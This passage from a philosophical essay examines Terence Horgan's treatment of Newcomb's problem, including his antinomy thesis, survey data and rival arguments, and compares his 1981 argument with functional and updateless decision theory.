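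Others have doubted that the problem is possible. Maitzen and Wilson argued in 2003 that its set-up generates a regress. José Luis Bermúdez, in a 2018 collection, argues that an ideal agent could never face it. He extends the reply about cravings in the smoking case to every supposed Newcomb problem, since an ideal agent already knows her own beliefs and desires. The reply is less persuasive when the being predicts the whole course of her reasoning, because she does not know how her reasoning will end until she has finished.

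### Two standards in conflict

In 2015 Horgan concluded that Newcomb's problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason". An antinomy is a conflict between principles that both seem correct. Here the principles are dominance, which favours taking two boxes, and maximising expected utility, which favours taking one. Horgan holds that the ordinary concept of practical rationality includes both standards and that they can conflict directly.

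The claim that the standards of practical rationality conflict goes further than the 1985 paper's claim of a stalemate. In a stalemate, one side may be right even though it cannot refute the other. If the standards conflict, a chooser can satisfy one only by violating the other, so neither one-boxing nor two-boxing is rational without qualification.

People could have a concept with such a conflict built into it and rarely notice in everyday life. When an act neither influences the state of the world nor provides evidence about it, the probability of each state is the same whichever act one performs. An act that does better in every state then also has the higher expected utility, so the two standards agree. People can learn and rely on both standards for years without meeting a case in which an act is strong evidence about a state it does not influence.

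A critic can answer that one of the principles is carelessly stated. Causal decision theorists calculate expected utility in a way that always agrees with dominance here, and Coelho cites the philosopher Michael Huemer for the view that expected utility, correctly understood, favours two-boxing. Evidential decision theorists can instead restrict dominance to states that are statistically independent of the act. Either amendment removes the conflict. Horgan therefore needs to show that both principles belong to practical rationality without these amendments. Thoughtful people's attraction to both is only modest evidence for that.

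The latest survey figures only partly fit his view. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* covers 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, of whom 1,071 answered the question about Newcomb's problem. The rest skipped it or were not familiar enough with it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% towards one, and 31% gave some other answer. (Respondents could choose more than one.) Decision theorists are much less divided. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown by specialism, 73% of the 48 who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

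Most of the people who know the problem best take a side, though one might expect them to be the most reluctant to do so if the conflict is real. This counts somewhat against Horgan, although 48 people is a small group, and many of them may have learned the subject from causal decision theorists.

### Choosing by regret

A person who accepts that the standards conflict still has to choose. Horgan wrote that, for him, one-boxing "wins the psychological tug of war" because of the regret he expects from each choice. If he takes one box, he will regret leaving behind $1,000 that he knew he could have taken. If he takes both, he will very probably regret being the kind of person the being expected to take both. He strongly prefers the first regret, so he will take only box 2 and collect his $1 million.

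Horgan offered this as a fact about himself, not as a proof that one-boxing is rational. It would fail as a proof because it compares a one-boxer who finds $1 million with a two-boxer who finds an empty box. A two-boxer would instead hold the contents of box 2 fixed and compare the possible regrets. If the box is empty, someone who takes it alone gets nothing and knows he could have had $1,000. If it is full, someone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and has very little to regret. So someone who finds Horgan's comparison the more natural one is probably already inclined to take one box.

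### Two attempts to break the stalemate

*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to show that two-boxers have no intelligible aim. Its example of the businessman and his rival rests on the principle that an aim that can be stated only with the word "would" justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it yields an aim that can be stated without it. The businessman's wish to beat his rival's $1 million rules out an easy deal worth $900,000, but gives him no reason to prefer a deal worth $3 million to one worth $2 million.

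By the same principle, the committed two-boxer's wish gives him no reason to prefer two boxes to one. Someone who has decided to take one box is better placed, because he can say he aims to get $1 million, which he thinks he would be very unlikely to get by taking both.

A two-boxer could suggest that he aims to leave no money behind. He can state this aim without "would", and only two-boxing achieves it. But someone who just wants to be rich minds leaving $1,000 behind only because he would otherwise have had it, and this explanation uses "would" again. The two-boxer's better option is to reject the principle. When people call one act better than another, they usually mean that it leads to more than the alternative would have, and it is not obvious why this comparison needs a further aim to support it.

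In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells (2019) base a new argument for two-boxing on a comparison of this kind. They first reject the usual argument, which depends on the principle that one should never choose an act when another does better in every state one cannot influence. Their counterexample involves a white and a black button, each connected to a box. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button it expects the chooser *not* to press, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

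Whichever box holds the money, pressing a button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, so a dominance argument favours the right hand. But people who use their right hand average 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $105 = $15, while people who use their left average 0.5 × $100 = $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that the chooser should use the left hand.

This looks like an argument for one-boxing, since one-boxers also end up richer. Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers are richer because they are lucky in the rooms they get, which nearly always contain over $1 million, while two-boxers' rooms nearly always contain $1,000. In the button case every room contains $105, so the left-handers' extra money reflects a better choice.

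Arif Ahmed disputes this way of comparing opportunities. He thinks choosers have equal opportunities when they believe that the same outcomes depend on what they intend to do. By that standard, one-boxers and two-boxers start with equal opportunities, provided the being is not a perfect predictor. Spencer objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that one could then improve people's opportunities just by deluding them. The objection has force, although a one-boxer can answer that the chooser's confidence in the being is not a delusion.

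The new argument for two-boxing uses an act's *actual value*, which is the value of the outcome that would result from it. People often cannot tell which act has the highest actual value. Suppose that a middle box contains $9, and that one of two outer boxes contains $10 while the other is empty. The outer box with $10 is the best choice, but someone who does not know which box that is should take the middle one. Spencer and Wells claim that a chooser must maximise actual value when he can know which act does so and would still know it after learning that he was going to perform that act. They call this condition *stable access*.

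In the button case, the chooser lacks stable access, because once he expects to press white with his right hand, he has reason to think that the money is in the black box. In Newcomb's problem he has stable access. He knows that the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than box 2 alone, and he still knows this after deciding to take both, so he should take both.

Spencer and Wells think a one-boxer can resist only by denying that the objectively best act is the one with the highest actual value. Ahmed suggested to them that an act could instead be measured by the value one would expect it to have after learning every fact that is evidentially independent of one's choice. They test this measure on a case in which the chooser can take either of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expects him to take one of the boxes, it puts $100 in the other, and if it expects him to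 take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. Suppose the $100 is in box A. Taking box A is then plainly best, but Ahmed's measure favours the envelope, because the contents of the boxes are not evidentially independent of the choice.

Horgan can also resist because Spencer and Wells define actual value with a "would" that excludes backtracking, which raises again the 1981 question of which reading should guide the chooser. The one-boxer can claim stable access too, since the chooser knows that his act will very probably match the prediction and will still know this once he has decided. Horgan can agree that two-boxing has the higher actual value, since he expects to regret the $1,000 he leaves behind. He can then say that the requirement to maximise actual value states the standard behind dominance more carefully but does not override the standard of expected utility.

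## How close Horgan comes to functional and updateless decision theory

Researchers concerned with artificial intelligence later arrived at one-boxing through theories that resemble Horgan's 1981 argument. Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory in a 2009 post on the online forum LessWrong, and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a paper on his timeless decision theory in 2010. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed these ideas into the view that one should choose as if settling the output of one's decision function wherever it is computed. A decision function is a rule that turns a person's beliefs and goals into an act.

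### One computation in two places

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the being's model of him to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but it would be odd if the sum came out differently on only one of them. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it. For Newcomb's problem with a being that is 99% accurate, the reasoning runs as follows.

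1. The chooser's act is the output of his decision function.
2. The being used an accurate model of that function to make its prediction, and filled box 2 accordingly.
3. If the function outputs one-boxing, he takes one box and the being very probably predicted it. The expected payoff is $990,000.
4. If the function outputs two-boxing, he takes both boxes and the being very probably predicted that. The expected payoff is $11,000.
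5. So the function should output one-boxing.

The calculation has the same form as Gibbard and Harper's, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the rival theories differ only in how they construct the hypothetical case where the chooser performs the act. A causal decision theorist changes the act and whatever it causes, while a functional decision theorist changes the function's output and everything that depends on it, including the prediction. In 1981 Horgan also kept Gibbard and Harper's formula and let its conditionals follow a non-causal dependence. If the being's predictions are 99% accurate, he gets the same two figures.

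Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that a person who follows this reasoning to the end, being almost sure that box 2 is full, may as well take both boxes. They say he could take both only if his function had output two-boxing, in which case the being would probably have left box 2 empty. Horgan's chooser can give much the same answer on the backtracking resolution. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) points out that the hypothetical worlds of functional decision theory may differ from ours in the past, while those of causal decision theory differ only in the future. Neither Horgan nor Yudkowsky and Soares think the choice sends a signal backwards in time.

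Yudkowsky and Soares also treat dominance much as Horgan does. They say that two-boxing dominates only if one holds the prediction fixed while varying the act. If one instead holds fixed that the prediction nearly always matches the act, switching to two boxes makes the chooser worse off. This distinction resembles the one between two notions of power in Horgan's 1985 paper. In *Can you control the past* (2021), Joe Carlsmith defends the related idea that people can "control" past events without causing them.

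But Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that dominance cannot settle which theory is right and that one should judge theories by how well their followers do, while Horgan concluded that neither side could refute the other. By 2015 he had dropped the conditionals that made his argument resemble functional decision theory and had accepted dominance as a real standard of practical rationality, so his later work is further from that theory than his first paper was.

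### What the dependence rests on

For Horgan, the state of box 2 follows from the act and the known correctness of the prediction. His argument does not depend on how the being made the prediction. Functional decision theory, by contrast, requires the being to have computed the chooser's decision function, or something close to it.

This extra requirement helps answer the objection that Horgan's entailment also runs from the contents of box 2 to the act. On the functional account, the act and the contents both depend on the function's output, which the chooser is working out as he deliberates.

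The drawback of functional decision theory is that it requires reasoning about logical impossibilities. If a function outputs one-boxing on a given input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336. Asking what would happen if it output two-boxing on the same input therefore involves a *counterpossible*, a supposition that could not be true. Horgan's backtracking requires only a possible world in which the chooser acts differently and the past differs to match.

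In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if one can prove that the function outputs one-boxing, one can also prove both "if it outputs two-boxing, the chooser gets $1 billion" and "if it outputs two-boxing, the chooser gets nothing". Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ran into this problem in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* when they tried to define updateless decision theory exactly. One of their procedures goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, stops at the first one it can prove some act leads to, and chooses that act. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it finds no proof that either act would exploit the copy, so it moves on to the next-best outcome, mutual cooperation, and cooperates.

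The same procedure can go wrong when it evaluates another program. Suppose the program always picks the lowest of three prizes. Because the program provably never picks the middle prize, the procedure can prove that picking it would bring the top prize, and may recommend doing so. Soares and Fallenstein show that this error does not arise when the procedure evaluates itself, but they had no general solution. Their other attempt uses a graph of which computations affect which, but they had no general method for drawing one. Levinstein and Soares also grant in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full version of the theory needs an account of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

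The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this gap the main objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). The blogger argues that if the being's model resembles the chooser's function but is not an exact copy, there is no fact about what the model would have output if the function had given an impossible answer. One could ask instead how likely the model is to output two-boxing given that the chooser's function does, but that would turn the theory into a form of evidential decision theory. Horgan avoids the objection because he never asks how one function varies with another. His standard of likeness between worlds is vague, but the chooser's knowledge that the being is right removes much of the vagueness.

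A reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), drops impossible suppositions. The chooser starts with the causal calculation, then looks for other processes that he can show match his own decision process, for example by inspecting or testing them. He weights each match by the probability that it is real. If *m* is the probability that the being's prediction is such a match, the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by *m* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so one-boxing is better if *m* is greater than one in a thousand. This version is closer to Horgan's argument because the chooser relies on evidence of a match and needs no theory of impossible worlds. But the chooser still has to check that the being is tracking his decision process and not just something correlated with it.

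### Genes, categories and termites

The smoking case shows this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares's version replaces the gene with a lesion. The lesion does not compute anyone's decision, so a functional decision theorist treats her chance of having it as unaffected by her choice, and smokes. By inference, Horgan's 1981 argument supports smoking only if her choice is loosely linked to whether she has the lesion.

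Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking case is badly confused, because the smoker has to be unsure of her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. They prefer a blackmail case. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1 million. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or if she has termites and will not pay. The letter explains all this, and she receives it.

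An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would show that there are no termites. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, someone who would pay on receiving the letter loses $100,900 on average, and someone who would refuse loses $100,000.

Horgan's reasoning appears to favour paying, though this too is an inference. The homeowner knows that the letter is true, and this knowledge does not rest on any belief about what she will do. So she knows that she will either pay and lose $1,000 or refuse and lose $1 million. If she disregards every other outcome, she should pay. This seems more worrying than the smoking case, because her confidence comes from the letter and not from an unusually strong link between genes and decisions. On his 2015 view, Horgan could say that the two standards of rationality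 conflict here as well, but he would need to explain why paying is much less tempting than one-boxing. Functional decision theory can explain this, because it holds that her decision function affects whether she receives the letter but not whether she has termites.

Functional decision theory's recommendation in Newcomb's problem also depends on how the being makes its prediction. If the being predicts two-boxing whenever it finds a certain gene, both Bentham's Bulldog and *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* interpret the theory as recommending two-boxing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill objects that the theory fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of the problem, although one-boxing was part of its motivation.

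Neal describes a realistic being that sorts people into categories by facts such as age or place of birth, and predicts each person's choice from how earlier members of their category chose. If functional decision theorists take both boxes here, they will tend to end up poorer than one-boxers, and can no longer defend their theory by arguing that its followers get rich. If they take one box, they have to suppose that a different output of their function would have changed what earlier people did, which Neal finds extravagant.

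Horgan's argument applies however the being makes its prediction, provided that the chooser can be nearly certain the prediction matches his choice without first forming a view about what he will do. Neal, however, thinks that sorting people into categories could never make the being's predictions nearly perfect, and that only simulating the chooser's thoughts could. If he is right, the versions of Newcomb's problem that best suit Horgan's argument are also ones in which functional decision theory recommends taking one box. Neal adds that such a simulation might be conscious. If it were, the chooser could not tell whether he was the simulation. Because the simulation's choice causes the being to fill box 2 or leave it empty, even causal decision theory would then recommend one-boxing.

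### When both boxes are transparent

Now suppose the chooser can see into both boxes. The being put $1 million in box 2 only if it predicted that he would take that box alone if he saw it was full. He sees the money there. Under causal and evidential decision theory alike, he should take both boxes, since he is then sure to get $1,001,000.

Functional decision theory still recommends one box. The chooser asks what his function should output when he sees a full box, and counts the cases in which he would have seen an empty one. Let *q* be the probability that he would take both boxes on seeing box 2 empty. With a 99% accurate being, the expected payoffs are:

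Taking one box when box 2 is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000

Taking both boxes when box 2 is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000

If he would certainly take both boxes on seeing an empty one, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. Updateless decision theory recommends the same choice, because it selects the policy that looks best before he takes any observations into account.

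Horgan's argument most likely supports taking both boxes here, though this is again an inference. The chooser can see the $1 million in box 2, so he knows it is there without relying on any belief about his act. He can disregard worlds where the box is empty, and in the remaining worlds two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The argument supports neither choice in the limit case, where he is certain that the being is right. That certainty and the sight of the money together entail that he will take one box, so there is no two-boxing outcome to compare. Horgan's reasoning depends on knowing what is in the box, and updateless decision theory sets that knowledge aside.

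Yudkowsky and Soares defend their verdict by comparing it to a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. People who would not pay once safe get left behind. Many people think the traveller should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two cases have the same structure. Horgan's reasoning seems to let the traveller keep his money, since he already knows he is safe.

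In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz answers that taking both transparent boxes is rational even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. MacAskill's best-known counterexample makes the same point with higher stakes. A chooser must take one of two boxes, and the right one costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that he would take the right one. He learns from a note that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, because a policy of taking it nearly always saves $100 without encountering a bomb.

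Bentham's Bulldog finds it absurd to burn to death for no benefit. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the chooser to a company that refuses to pay ransoms so that criminals will leave it alone, and accepts the rare disaster as part of following a good policy. Horgan's chooser would presumably use his knowledge of the bomb and pay the $100. So Horgan's approach avoids the most alarming verdict of functional decision theory, but it gives the stranded traveller no reason to pay.

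### Resemblance and influence

Horgan partly anticipated functional decision theory and, to a lesser extent, updateless decision theory. In 1981, 28 years before Dai's post, he argued that a dependence other than causation should govern the conditionals used to calculate expected utility. But he did not trace that dependence to a shared computation or propose choosing policies before making observations.

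There is little evidence that Horgan influenced either theory. A LessWrong user quoted his passage on logical dependence for readers interested in decision theory, but this shows only that one reader thought it relevant. Yudkowsky may have come across Horgan's work, since he recommends *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, the anthology that contains Horgan's first two papers, in his post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper cites another chapter of that book but does not cite Horgan.

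The 2017 bibliography also omits Horgan. Yudkowsky and Soares name Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham, Gary Drescher, David Gauthier, Dai and Yudkowsky himself as having explored similar ideas. According to Soares and Fallenstein, Dai and Yudkowsky independently discovered that one should consider changes to the output of an algorithm and not just to a physical act. Horgan could also have reached a similar position without influencing them. Philosophers writing on one-boxing have noticed his work, and Viger and colleagues list his 1981 paper among the defences of one-boxing.
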